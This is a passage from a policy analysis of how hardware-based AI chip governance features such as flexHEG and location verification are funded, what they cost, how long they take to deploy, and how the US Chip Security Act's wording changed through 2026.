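- Oregon State University: $271,000
- Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst: $233,000, split two to one
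- Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec: $29,000
- Center for AI Safety: $22,000

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave $2.7 million, all for the three companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, gave $1 million, all for universities and nonprofits. Blake Borgeson, a biotechnology entrepreneur, added $0.4 million spread across every grant.

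These are recommendations, and the fund warned that some grants might fall through. They are also poor evidence of what a prototype costs. Four advisers estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and the donors decided how much weight to give each adviser. Amodo's $1,229,000 therefore reflects how much good the advisers thought more money would do there, compared with the other applicants.

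### What the grants could buy

Sorting the grants by stage takes some guesswork. The fund described all of them as general support and named a project only for Earendil's two grants. The standards project clearly belongs to the standard stage and received 14 percent of the money. If the other grants to companies paid for prototypes and the grants to universities and nonprofits paid for research, prototypes got 60 percent and research 26 percent. But a university team may well have built hardware, and a company may have spent part of its grant on design studies.

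At $400,000 per engineer per year, the $4.1 million round could pay for about 10 engineer-years of work. Petrie and Aarne think the guarantee processor alone would take 10 to 40. University researchers cost less, so the round bought somewhat more labor, but still not enough to build a complete flexHEG. The lack of a complete device by early 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the idea is impractical, and better evidence that the 12-month target was unrealistic for the money.

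### Longview's 2025 offer

A second call came in 2025 with a possible budget more than twice as large. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* expected to award $2 million to $10 million for mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years. Longview preferred firmware updates and retrofits to anything that needed a new chip design. It had four priorities:

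- Location checks accurate to about 100 to 500 kilometers
- Licenses that a chip needs to keep running at full speed
- Limits on outgoing data, to make it harder to steal an AI model
- Sensors that infer a chip's work from signals such as its power use

Longview also wanted secure enclosures for existing Nvidia GPUs and was willing to pay people to attack them. It considered using dedicated teams, closed competitions for vetted experts and open contests for this. It already knew of an early prototype for locating chips and wanted someone to fix its weaknesses, including its reliance on the server's ordinary processor.

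The most ambitious item was a new organization with full-time staff that would build working flexHEGs within two to three years. Longview was exploring a first grant of $2 million to $10 million for it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a complete flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million, so even a $10 million grant would only have matched the low end, and the organization would have needed more donors almost immediately.

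The call closed in June 2025, and Longview planned to decide within three months of receiving each full application. Its page about the call names no winners, so this section counts the whole sum as offered, not paid, though Longview may have made grants without announcing them there. Forecasting AI Futures reported in early 2026 that there were no active flexHEG projects, so the flexHEG organization probably does not exist, at least publicly.

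### Policy groups get more steady support than builders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not repeat the hardware round in 2025. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $34.33 million, all from Tallinn, but had no track for hardware. Among the 2024 flexHEG recipients, only the Center for AI Safety appears again, with $289,000. The others may not have applied or may have found other backers, so their absence does not show that Tallinn rejected them.

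The round recommended grants to several organizations that work on chip policy, including $1,022,000 for a technology and security center at RAND, a research organization, $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI and $572,000 for IAPS. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Foundation for American Innovation, which both support the Chip Security Act, were to get $772,000 and $777,000. The five grants total $3.9 million, nearly as much as the whole flexHEG round. But all five are general support, and the groups work on many subjects besides chips, so only part of the money would have gone to chip governance.

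A few donors therefore support engineers, policy researchers and campaigners on the same side of the argument. Tallinn supplied two thirds of the flexHEG money. FLI, the second-largest donor, employs Petrie, one of flexHEG's main designers. FLI also funds the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes the newsletter Transformer. Transformer disclosed this funding in its article on location checks. The 2025 round included a recommendation of another $783,000 for Tarbell.

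This makes independent tests more valuable and leaves the field vulnerable if one or two donors withdraw. It doesn't make their estimates wrong, and the Semiconductor Industry Association's members have at least as strong an interest in the opposite conclusion.

### What governments have funded

The British government has come closest to funding this work directly. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned the 2025 flexHEG reports by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists four payments to Amodo Design in August and September 2025, totaling about £964,000 ($1.3 million). This is slightly more than the amount recommended for the firm in the flexHEG round. But ARIA describes each payment only as a "Research Project", and an engineering firm takes on many kinds of work, so the money can't be counted as spending on chip governance.

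ARIA's larger programs only touch on the subject. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes a program of nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate securely. One strand covers "cyber-physical primitives", basic tools that connect digital security to physical objects. A tamper-evident seal might qualify, but most of the program is unrelated to chips.

ARIA also makes smaller grants. Its *Trust Everything, Everywhere* includes an active project called "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification", in a group that studies mathematical ways to verify, understand and control AI systems. The group's aim is much broader than checking whether a chip's owner obeys a rule. In 2025 ARIA planned to spend £200,000 on about 10 short projects about trust. A call in June 2026 raised the limit to £500,000 per project, again for about 10 projects, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). Hardware and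 silicon security was one of 12 suggested fields, alongside astrophysics and synthetic biology. One of those grants to a chip governance team would match the size of the larger university grants in the flexHEG round.

The US government has offered much more money, but for tracking shipments. In August 2026 the State Department's Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs published the *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), which invited proposals for a system to certify companies and cargo in the AI supply chain. The department expected to make three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, and applicants had less than two weeks to apply. The system would verify cargo cryptographically and use AI to assess risks, but the listing does not mention any feature inside a chip.

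A cargo record could still help a chip governance system because it might show where a crate left the approved route, which a ping-based check can't do. The record ends at delivery, so the two would work better together. But the State Department might spend up to $150 million on one of them, and no US agency has publicly offered anything similar for the other.

No public award for a governance feature seems to have resulted from the AI Action Plan's recommendation on location checks, the trade groups' request for a technical review, or Longview's invitation to plan a tamper-resistance program on the scale of those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The published totals leave out classified research and any spending by the European Union and China.

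### Companies that pay, and companies that would profit

Nvidia developed Fleet Intelligence for its commercial value and later adapted it for export audits. Funding a feature this way is efficient, but it works only when customers want most of what the feature does.

Other companies sell location checks. GeoComply, which confirms where users are for streaming services and betting companies, co-wrote *The Chip Security Act* (February 2026), which urges Congress to pass the bill and make location verification "a core element" of US strategic controls. GeoComply has an obvious interest in a mandate, which would make an optional purchase compulsory. The company also argues that location checks would let honest buyers prove that they follow the rules and would make officials more willing to approve large exports.

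A vendor's commercial interest is a good reason to discount its own figures for cost and accuracy until somebody else has tested them, though it does not affect the physics that ping-based location checks rely on. Commercial interest may also influence which features get attention. Several companies can already sell location checks and so have a reason to lobby for them, but nobody has a comparable business in on-chip metering for treaties.

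### The cost of each stage

Philanthropic grants show roughly what research and small prototypes cost. The costs of later stages are estimates, and the figure for standards is only an illustration. If five companies each assigned two engineers to a standard for two years, at $400,000 a year per engineer, they would spend $8 million before paying for any laboratory tests. Earendil's $564,000 would cover about 17 months of one engineer's time.

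| Stage | Typical cost | Known funders and sums |
|---|---|---|
| Research | About $0.2 million to $0.7 million per project (estimate from grant sizes) | Survival and Flourishing Fund: $1.07 million to universities and nonprofits (recommended awards, stage inferred). Innovate UK Business Connect lists up to £500,000 per project from ARIA (offer, many fields) |
| Prototype | $0.5 million to $1.2 million for a small team's work (estimate from grant sizes); $10 million to $100 million for a complete flexHEG (estimate) | Survival and Flourishing Fund: $2.47 million to Amodo, TamperSec and Earendil (recommended awards, stage inferred). Longview Philanthropy: $2 million to $10 million (offer, including some research) |
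| Standard | About $8 million for five companies over two years (illustrative estimate) | Survival and Flourishing Fund: $564,000 to Earendil (recommended award). Chipmakers and cloud companies: engineers for Caliptra and OpenTitan (sums not public) |
| Tape-out-ready design | $10 million to $60 million for a companion chip (estimate) | US Defense Department: $4.8 million for GUARD, which protects the chip's owner (award for a different purpose) |
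| Fielded feature | For location checks, under $1 million for firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks (estimates) | Nvidia: Fleet Intelligence (sum not public) |

Estimates of the cost of location checks differ widely. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, assumed 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that price, $1 million would run only 10 servers for four years, with nothing left for the firmware.

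Much of the difference probably comes from how precise the check must be. Ten well-placed servers might be enough to show that chips in a few large data centers are not in China, but a regulator who wanted good accuracy worldwide would need hundreds. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial" and expects ping-based checks to scale better than inspections as companies deploy more chips. Most of the servers' cost is fixed, while each inspection needs people on site.

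### Why the middle stages lack sponsors

Philanthropic money has gone mainly to small teams because a foundation can give one $500,000 without a chipmaker's permission, the team publishes something within a year or two, and the foundation loses little if the project fails. Longview preferred firmware and retrofits for the same reasons. It also expected that the major chipmakers might eventually design and manufacture the features themselves, and wanted to fund work that would answer questions for them or show that the features were feasible.

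Funding alone is not enough at the standard stage. Earendil can write a specification, but Nvidia and AMD must adopt it, and their engineers' time is worth more to them than a foundation could reasonably pay. Location rules and tamper tests would also do little for those companies' own servers, unlike Caliptra.

Finishing a design is the least attractive stage for a donor to fund. Designing a companion chip might use up several years of a foundation's budget for this subject, and the design would lose value each time the hardware around it changed. The donor would have nothing to show the public until a law made the design useful, and that law might never pass. A defense ministry can pay that much because it wants to use the chip itself.

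Independent adversarial testing of prototypes is relatively cheap but also short of money, for a different reason. A startup that pays for a test risks learning that its product does not work just as it is looking for customers. Chipmakers have little to gain from showing that a rival's device fails, and may worry that a good result would bring a mandate closer. The 2024 flexHEG call and Longview's call both offered to pay for adversarial testing, but no grant in the 2024 list names it as its purpose. Officials deciding whether to rely on a feature would benefit most from the results, so it makes sense for them to pay.

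### Who should pay

Engineering adds little to the cost of each chip when it is spread over many chips. If a landmark network at the high end of the estimate served 1 million chips, it would cost $12.50 per chip per year, about 0.04 percent of a $30,000 price. Developing a complete flexHEG for $100 million would add $100 per chip across the same number of chips. That figure excludes the enclosures, extra cooling, repairs and downtime, which could easily cost more than the design.

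Chipmakers are the obvious party to pay for building a feature such as location checks into their products. They hold the firmware keys and earn the revenue from exports that the checks are meant to make safer. CNAS (2025) recommended that chip designers implement location checks in software, so that an owner can prove a chip is not in China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that chipmakers would also gain sales, because without location checks officials must choose between restricting exports broadly and letting more chips leak to China.

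The sales argument depends on what officials do afterward. A chipmaker that ships the feature today has no guarantee that the Bureau of Industry and Security will approve any additional exports, and it may lose customers who dislike being tracked. If Nvidia adopted a strict feature and AMD did not, some of those customers could switch to AMD. This helps explain why a company might reasonably refuse to spend $1 million on firmware even though its chip exports bring in billions.

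Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes to make the reward for better security explicit. The government would certify chips that met security goals, such as detecting smuggling and enforcing limits on use, and would tighten export controls only on chips that failed. Chipmakers would weigh the cost of better security against the sales they would lose without it, and could choose their own methods. One suggested method is selling chips in fixed sets, which requires no remote control.

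This approach would probably raise more private money than any grant program, but it would depend on public spending at the standard stage, because a certifier needs tests and nobody has yet written suitable tamper tests for AI chips. It would also tighten rules on buyers in countries that have done nothing wrong, and they might see the certificate as a condition imposed by Washington.

The case for taxpayers funding testing, landmark servers and enforcement is strong because the public gets most of the benefit. Chipmakers should not hire their own examiners. Even the certified third party that CSET wants to run the landmarks would have a reason to be lenient if it depended on Nvidia for its income. The government could avoid that problem by collecting a small fee on each exported chip and paying the third party itself. Raising even $10 million a year from a million chips would take only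 $10 per chip. Congress would still have to keep the fee in line with the number of landmarks, and a vendor such as GeoComply would have a reason to recommend more landmarks than necessary.

Public money from one country is a poor way to fund hardware for a treaty. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an enclosure that the Pentagon paid for, and American officials would feel the same about one from a Chinese ministry. Foundations could pay two laboratories to examine each other's verifiers before their governments were ready to cooperate. The 2024 round could not pay a Chinese company, so the foundations would need different rules, as well as donors beyond a few Western organizations.

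Large buyers could also pay without a new law. Microsoft and Google planned to require Caliptra in the chips they bought, which gave manufacturers a reason to build it in. A government that buys or rents AI chips could ask in its contracts for signed location replies that an independent server can check. It has an ordinary interest in knowing that nobody has moved its machines, and chipmakers could offer the same firmware to other customers.

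## How much deployment time each stage saves

If a law required a new governance feature tomorrow, most AI chips would still lack it for years. Engineers would first have to finish developing the feature. Chipmakers would then have to add it to a chip whose design was still open and manufacture that chip. After that, customers would have to buy enough of the new chips to outnumber the old ones.

Research, prototypes, standards and finished designs all shorten development but do little to shorten the design cycle. Turnover, the replacement of older chips with ones that have the feature, can begin before the law passes only if chipmakers are already selling the new ones.

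### Published estimates of the wait

In 2024 CNAS estimated that it could take leading firms 18 months to four years of serious work to make AI chips secure enough for governance. Ansari, citing the same work by Onni Aarne and colleagues, adds another four years for these chips to spread widely enough. The total is 5.5 to 8 years.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that deploying a feature built into the chip or its circuit board takes 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. They allow one to four years for chipmakers to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier AI. They base the second range on Epoch AI's data about past generations of Nvidia chips. The first is a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its schedules, though some sources say a major change takes three years from design to rollout.

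Aarne worked on both of these estimates, so they are less independent than they look, and their development times rest largely on expert judgment. OpenTitan, a much simpler chip, took more than seven years to reach a product, although its partners had no legal deadline.

The newsletter Forecasting AI Futures estimates that deploying sealed chips that could resist a state would take 6 to 12 years from early 2026. It starts from CNAS's figure of four to eight years for full tamper-proofing, subtracts one year for progress since 2024, and adds three to five years for major data centers to replace their chips. Retrofitted hardware that only shows evidence of tampering, combined with inspections, might take three to eight years. Both ranges assume generous funding and willing chipmakers, and the newsletter adds about a year if companies wait for a draft policy before starting serious work.

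Some approaches would shorten the wait. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with a serious effort, inspectors could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centers within a few years. One of its schemes would install separate, narrow-purpose verification hardware beside the AI chips, without replacing the chips. A RAND report that Ansari cites suggests adapting the H100's existing activity counters and adding logic that caps them according to a license. This would save development time, but if the added logic had to go into silicon, it would still require a chip design cycle and time for new chips to replace those in use.

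### How fast new chips take over

Turnover is the easiest part to calculate. Let S be the computing power of the installed base on the day every new chip starts to carry the feature. If total computing power grows by a factor g each year, it reaches S × g^t after t years. The old chips still supply S, so their share is g^(−t), and coverage is:

**coverage = 1 − g^(−t)**

This ignores retirements, which would raise coverage because owners would mostly scrap chips without the feature.

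The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, coverage is 57 percent after one year and reaches 90 percent after about 2.8 years. In Epoch AI's newer data for the whole market, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total grows at the same rate, so 2.5 is a reasonable value for g. A November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a similar figure for capacity, 2.6-fold in a year.

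| Growth per year (g) | Where the figure comes from | Coverage after 1 year | After 2 years | Years to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Hypothetical slowdown | 33% | 56% | 5.7 |
| 2.3 | Nvidia chips since 2019 | 57% | 81% | 2.8 |
| 2.5 | Quarterly sales since 2024 | 60% | 84% | 2.5 |
| 3.0 | Total computing power in 2025 | 67% | 89% | 2.1 |
| 3.3 | All major designers since 2022 | 70% | 91% | 1.9 |

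The formula somewhat underestimates the time to reach 90 percent coverage, because a new feature doesn't appear in every new chip at once. Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell chips in volume in late 2024, and they largely displaced the H100 and H200 during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If the share of new chips with the feature rose evenly from zero to 100 percent over a year, 90 percent coverage would arrive about six months later. Customers also need time to install chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one or two quarters between sale and operation. With both corrections, 90 percent coverage takes about 3.3 to 3.5 years.

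Coverage also depends on which chipmakers adopt the feature. If Nvidia alone adopted it and kept its share of about two thirds of the market's computing power, coverage would be 60 percent after two and a half years and could never exceed 67 percent.

Slower growth would be a bigger problem. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the industry is adding computing power at an annual rate equal to about 92 percent of the installed base. If sales stayed at that level instead of growing, coverage would be 48 percent after a year and would take nearly ten years to reach 90 percent. Some slowdown is likely. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and thinks the top AI companies can keep up their present growth for only a few more years unless the wider economy changes dramatically.

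A large amount of computing power can also remain unregulated even when coverage is high. By the end of 2025 the world had bought AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. If every chip sold after that carried a new feature, coverage would pass 90 percent in mid-2028. Unless their owners had retired them, the older chips would still be running, with nearly 12 times the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. An export rule could still work, because it mostly concerns new shipments, but inspectors enforcing a treaty that limits large training runs would need another way to monitor the old chips.

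Turnover is faster at the companies that buy the most new hardware. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, new chips would make up 75 percent of its computing power after one year and 90 percent after 20 months. A rule aimed only at frontier developers could therefore take effect sooner, but Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

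### What remains to be done after each stage

Suppose a feature on the main chip takes three years to develop, which is within CNAS's range, and the first chips with it go on sale 18 months after the design is finished. Reaching 90 percent coverage takes another 30 months of turnover, so deployment takes four years from the finished design, the same as Ansari reports.

In the schedule, research saves 6 months, a prototype another 12, a standard another 6 and a finished design the last 12, but this division of the three years of development is a guess.

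| Work finished before the mandate | Months until first sale | Months until 90% coverage | Coverage 3 years after the mandate | Coverage 5 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 84 | 0% | 37% |
| Research | 48 | 78 | 0% | 60% |
| Prototype | 36 | 66 | 0% | 84% |
| Standard | 30 | 60 | 37% | 90% |
| Tape-out-ready design | 18 | 48 | 75% | 96% |
| Feature fielded one year earlier | Already on sale | 18 | 97% | Over 99% |

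A finished design cuts the seven-year wait by three years. Deploying the feature a year before the mandate cuts another two and a half years, because the wait no longer includes the design cycle and chip turnover starts 12 months earlier. It would also give the regulator 60 percent coverage on the day the law took effect.

The 18-month design cycle could easily be longer. Forecasting AI Futures notes that Nvidia introduces a new data center architecture every one to two years. A block that misses one chip's design freeze has to wait for the next chip, so a finished design saves the most time when its sponsors know the chipmaker's schedule.

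Delay also makes any later retrofit bigger. If the installed base grows 2.5-fold a year, it would be about four times its present size after 18 months and about 62 times after 54 months. Growth probably won't last long enough to reach 62 times, but even a much smaller increase would leave a regulator with far more old chips to deal with.

### What AI-assisted engineering can speed up

AI models can already shorten some of this work. By OpenAI's count, its Jalapeño chip reached tape-out in half the usual time or less. OpenAI's models helped, but Broadcom's experience and library of existing circuits must have helped too.

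AI models are most useful for work done on a computer, such as writing circuit code, simulating it and preparing firmware. Petrie and colleagues hope that AI programming tools will reduce the cost of keeping verification methods up to date. They also imagine governments assigning AI systems to write new methods quickly, while other AI systems with at least as much computing power check them for mistakes.

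Physical work would limit how much time AI could save. Suppose that 24 of the 36 months of development go to computer-based work (design, verification and firmware) and the other 12 to making test chips, running them in hot servers and letting attackers try to open them. If AI made the computer-based work four times as fast, development would fall from 36 months to 18, and the whole wait for 90 percent coverage would fall from 84 months to 66. Even if the computer-based work took no time, the wait would still be 60 months.

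AI could shorten the design cycle as well, but factories and test laboratories would still limit it. Nvidia's Rubin chips took more than half a year to go from the first finished silicon to production shipments. Faster engineers would have little effect on turnover, which depends on factory output, new data centers and customers' budgets. They could help indirectly by designing more powerful chips, which would raise g.

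### Firmware on chips already in use

A firmware update doesn't require new chips, so it avoids the design cycle and most of the wait for older chips to be replaced. According to Forecasting AI Futures, chipmakers could develop basic location checks or licensing this way in months, though without strong security.

Coverage from a firmware update depends on how much of the installed base receives it. If a fraction r of existing computing power gets the update, every new chip ships with it, and total computing power grows by a factor of g each year, coverage after t years is 1 − (1 − r) × g^(−t). By Epoch AI's count, five companies own 71 percent of AI computing power, so r would be 0.71 if they all updated their chips at once. With g at 2.5, coverage would reach 88 percent a year later. New silicon would need 16 months of sales to reach 71 percent, on top of development and the design cycle.

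That is a best case. Google and Amazon would have to write versions of the update for their own chips, and some older chips may lack the security hardware it needs. Large American companies are also the owners who matter least for an export rule, while a smuggler could keep running the old firmware.

Petrie and Aarne propose that each operating license set the oldest firmware version that may run, which would force owners to update. The license could arrive by any channel, including a one-way link that lets data into an isolated data center but not out.

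The length of the license sets how long an owner can ignore a new rule. The chip also needs a reliable way to measure time. If it counted its own operating cycles, an owner could leave it idle and save its licensed cycles for later.

Chips can enforce a firmware mandate only if they already check for licenses when the rule arrives. The license check must therefore be deployed in advance, and it is a form of the remote control that Nvidia calls a kill switch. Without it, the mandate relies on owners to cooperate or on inspectors to find those who don't.

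Hardware retrofits take longer than firmware updates but can be more secure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data center chips would take 2 to 10 person-years and could produce something usable within one to three years. Technicians would then have to install the equipment site by site. Rebuilding.tech suggests staged compliance dates because some location checks could start with little delay, while other mechanisms might need years of R&D.

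### What a saved month has to be worth

A sponsor who pays for a stage in advance is buying a chance of saving time. If the stage costs c, saves m months and has a probability p of being needed, the expected saving is p × m months. The stage breaks even when each month saved is worth:

**c / (p × m)**

If a sponsor could finish a design for $10 million, near the low end for a companion chip, it might save 12 months should a mandate later need that design. With a 20 percent chance of such a mandate, the expected saving is 2.4 months, so the spending breaks even if each month saved is worth about $4.2 million.

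For an export rule, $4.2 million is a low bar. At $30,000 per chip, it buys about 140 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of about 17,000 H100s is smuggled into China each month. A feature that stopped 1 percent of that flow would keep more than $4.2 million worth of chips a month from being smuggled. However, the market price is only a rough measure of the harm a smuggled chip does, and Nvidia's existing location tool has already saved much of the time that a new design for location checks might have saved.

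A treaty has no comparable yardstick. Someone who thinks a month of unverified AI development carries even a small risk of catastrophe would value a saved month at far more than $4.2 million, while someone who considers such a treaty pointless would value a saved month at nothing. The formula is still useful to both because it separates their disagreement about the value of time from any disagreement about cost and likelihood.

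In early 2026, the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures put the chance that the United States would require location checks on exported chips before 2028 at about 50 percent. It gave a 25 percent chance to an EU hardware requirement before 2029, 35 percent to allied countries coordinating on tamper-evident or tamper-proof hardware by 2030, and 15 percent to a US–China treaty involving such features by 2030. The newsletter says it based these numbers largely on intuition. A mandate might need a different design from the one the sponsor paid for, so p is usually lower than the chance of a mandate.

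Preparation can also change p. If tamper-evident hardware were available by 2029, the newsletter would double its estimate for the US–China treaty to about 30 percent. A $10 million project that saved 12 months would then break even if each month saved were worth $2.8 million, compared with $5.6 million at 15 percent. People who want the treaty would count this as a benefit of building early, and it is also why some opponents of mandates object to prototypes.

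### When a design goes out of date

A shelved design loses value as chips change. It may become less likely to fit the new chips, or save less time if it does fit.

| Case | Cost | Months saved | Chance of use | Break-even value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design stays current at no extra cost | $10 million | 12 | 20% | $4.2 million |
| Half the chance that it still fits | $10 million | 12 | 10% | $8.3 million |
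| Stale design that saves only 4 months | $10 million | 4 | 20% | $12.5 million |
| $3 million a year for 4 years to keep it current | $22 million | 12 | 20% | $9.2 million |

In this example, keeping the design current more than doubles its cost but is still a better deal than letting it go out of date. That would no longer be true if updates cost more than about $5 million a year. Sponsors can also reduce the problem by choosing reusable parts. Petrie and Aarne would start with a network card because engineers could later adapt its circuits, code and algorithms elsewhere in the system.

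In the longer term, hardware controls as a whole may become less useful. Ansari argues that they depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may not last much longer than the controls take to develop and deploy. Ansari thinks large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if developers also learned to train frontier models across many small sites. A feature that takes seven years to spread might then be useful for only a short time.

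### When there is no time for new silicon

The break-even formula gives every saved month the same value, which is wrong if a government needs the feature by a certain date. Suppose it needs good coverage three years after the mandate, perhaps because dangerous AI systems are coming sooner than expected. In the illustrative schedule, starting from a finished design would give it 75 percent coverage by then, while starting from a prototype would give it none because the first chips with the feature would only just be going on sale.

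A prototype would save 18 months of development, but that would not help meet this deadline unless someone had also funded the standard or the finished design. With a two-year deadline, even a finished design would bring coverage to only 37 percent. With a ten-year deadline, the government could start from nothing and still pass 90 percent, so preparation would matter much less.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that built-in off-switches would be especially valuable if AI risks changed rapidly. A late start would also hurt most in that case, because the paper's design needs new chips. Anyone who expects very powerful AI within two or three years should therefore give little weight to starting new chip designs now. Firmware and hardware retrofits could still be ready in time, as could features already in chips on sale.

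Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEG may prove unnecessary or too late, but still think the research is worth funding. One reason is that it could be useful without covering the installed base. If rival governments trusted even a few devices, possibly just working prototypes, they could use them to test an AI model together without either side revealing its secrets.

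## Whether laws ask for what has been prepared

Preparing a governance feature early saves time only if a later mandate requires that feature. The US Chip Security Act is the closest thing to such a mandate, and by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defense bill. Its supporters have rewritten it several times since May 2025. The latest versions deal only with smuggling, and some companies could comply without adding anything to a chip.

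### How the Chip Security Act changed

The May 2025 bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored it in the Senate. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the bill, lists cosponsors as far apart politically as Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley.

That August, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, drafted a version for that year's defense bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) allowed a full year but would still have required exported chips to have a mechanism that "permits location verification".

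The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed another version 42–0 in March 2026. It kept the one-year deadline but now required a mechanism to allow reliable checks on whether a chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern", such as China. A chip's location and an inspector's count of the chips in a building can both provide evidence of that. Huizenga's August draft had already listed inspections as an acceptable mechanism, but the new wording made it easier to rely on them.

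On June 28, 2026, Huizenga filed a further amendment, this time for the 2027 defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) puts a study ahead of the requirement:

1. On the day of enactment, Commerce starts to assess which mechanisms could detect smuggling, what they would cost and how to encourage companies to adopt them.
2. Within 210 days, it reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require.
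3. Within 270 days, it publishes a proposed rule.
4. Within one year, it issues the final rule and imposes the requirement.

This leaves 60 days between the report and the proposed rule, and 95 more before the final rule. Caliptra's founders needed more than a year to write a specification they all wanted. An agreed message format and timing rules for landmark servers would be very useful to Commerce in those months, but only if engineers had finished most of the work beforehand.

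| Version | Time to impose the requirement | What a mechanism must make possible | Later improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | 180 days | Location verification | Commerce must require them |
| August 2025 draft | 1 year | Location verification | Commerce must require them |
| March 2026 committee version | 1 year | Checks for illegal diversion | Commerce may require them |
| June 2026 amendment | 1 year, after a report to Congress | Checks for illegal diversion, in line with Commerce's own recommendations | Commerce may require them |

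Huizenga's June text is looser than the committee's in two other ways. It applies the requirement only as far as it fits Commerce's recommendations, while the committee's version applied it "to the maximum extent practicable". It also lets Commerce decide whether to make companies report chips that failed a check, which the committee's version obliged Commerce to do.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

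Lawmakers often attach other bills to the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, Senate negotiators planned to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills through a manager's amendment, a package of changes from the bill's leaders, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to foreign competitors, and the MATCH Act would stop China from getting chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

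The House passed its own defense bill that month by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Huizenga's June text shows what one leading supporter wanted, but filing an amendment does not put it in the bill, and the final wording could differ.

On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed, and Bloomberg expected them to release the whole package within days, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

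Two days later, Senator Banks was still urging the Senate to pass it, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed the House's texts but no negotiated one. The Chip Security Act was therefore very close to passing but not yet law, and the public could not read its final wording.

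### What "feasible and appropriate" would allow

Huizenga's August 2025 draft and both 2026 versions limit the requirement to methods that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Commerce would have a year to write its rule, but methods that became feasible during that year would not qualify.

Some laws instead require things before anyone has shown how to do them. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut major exhaust pollutants by about 90 percent within roughly five years, although they had no proven way to do it. They won extra time, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Under the Chip Security Act, by contrast, the first rule could not include a feature that nobody had shown to be feasible by enactment, even if officials wanted it.

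This is the strongest legal argument for preparing early. It also makes the dispute over whether tracking works legally relevant. When the Semiconductor Industry Association calls on-chip mechanisms "potentially infeasible", it is arguing that Commerce could not require them. Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurances and the 100,000 GPUs on Fleet Intelligence are both evidence against that argument.

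None of the versions defines "feasible". A chipmaker could argue that a method is feasible only after it has worked in many countries against owners who cheat. Commerce could answer that timing a signed reply is plainly feasible, because engineers have done it on an H100. If Lucid Computing's tests showed in 2027 that a method resists tampering, they would support the claim that it was already feasible in 2026, but only if the method existed then.

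Commerce would have the main say. Huizenga's June text applies a section of the 2018 export control law that exempts such decisions from most of the usual court review of agency rules. A company that thought the rule infeasible would have little chance of stopping it in court, so it would have a strong reason to argue its case during the 210-day assessment.

### A second chance for later features

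The clause applies only to the first rule. Huizenga's June text requires a review of possible improvements within two years of enactment, then another each year for three years. The date of enactment does not limit what those reviews may recommend. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first review would be due by December 2028 and the last by December 2031. Commerce could take up to two years after each review to require the improvements it identified.

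In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a critic with no legal training, objects that better mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. That is a serious delay for an export control, but it gives a team building a prototype a date to aim for. A team that started in 2027 could have test results before the first review.

Each review must also estimate the cost of tampering with a mechanism, disabling it or getting around it "at-scale". Independent attackers who recorded their hours and equipment would produce the evidence Commerce has to collect, so the reviews would give the government a direct reason to pay for their tests.

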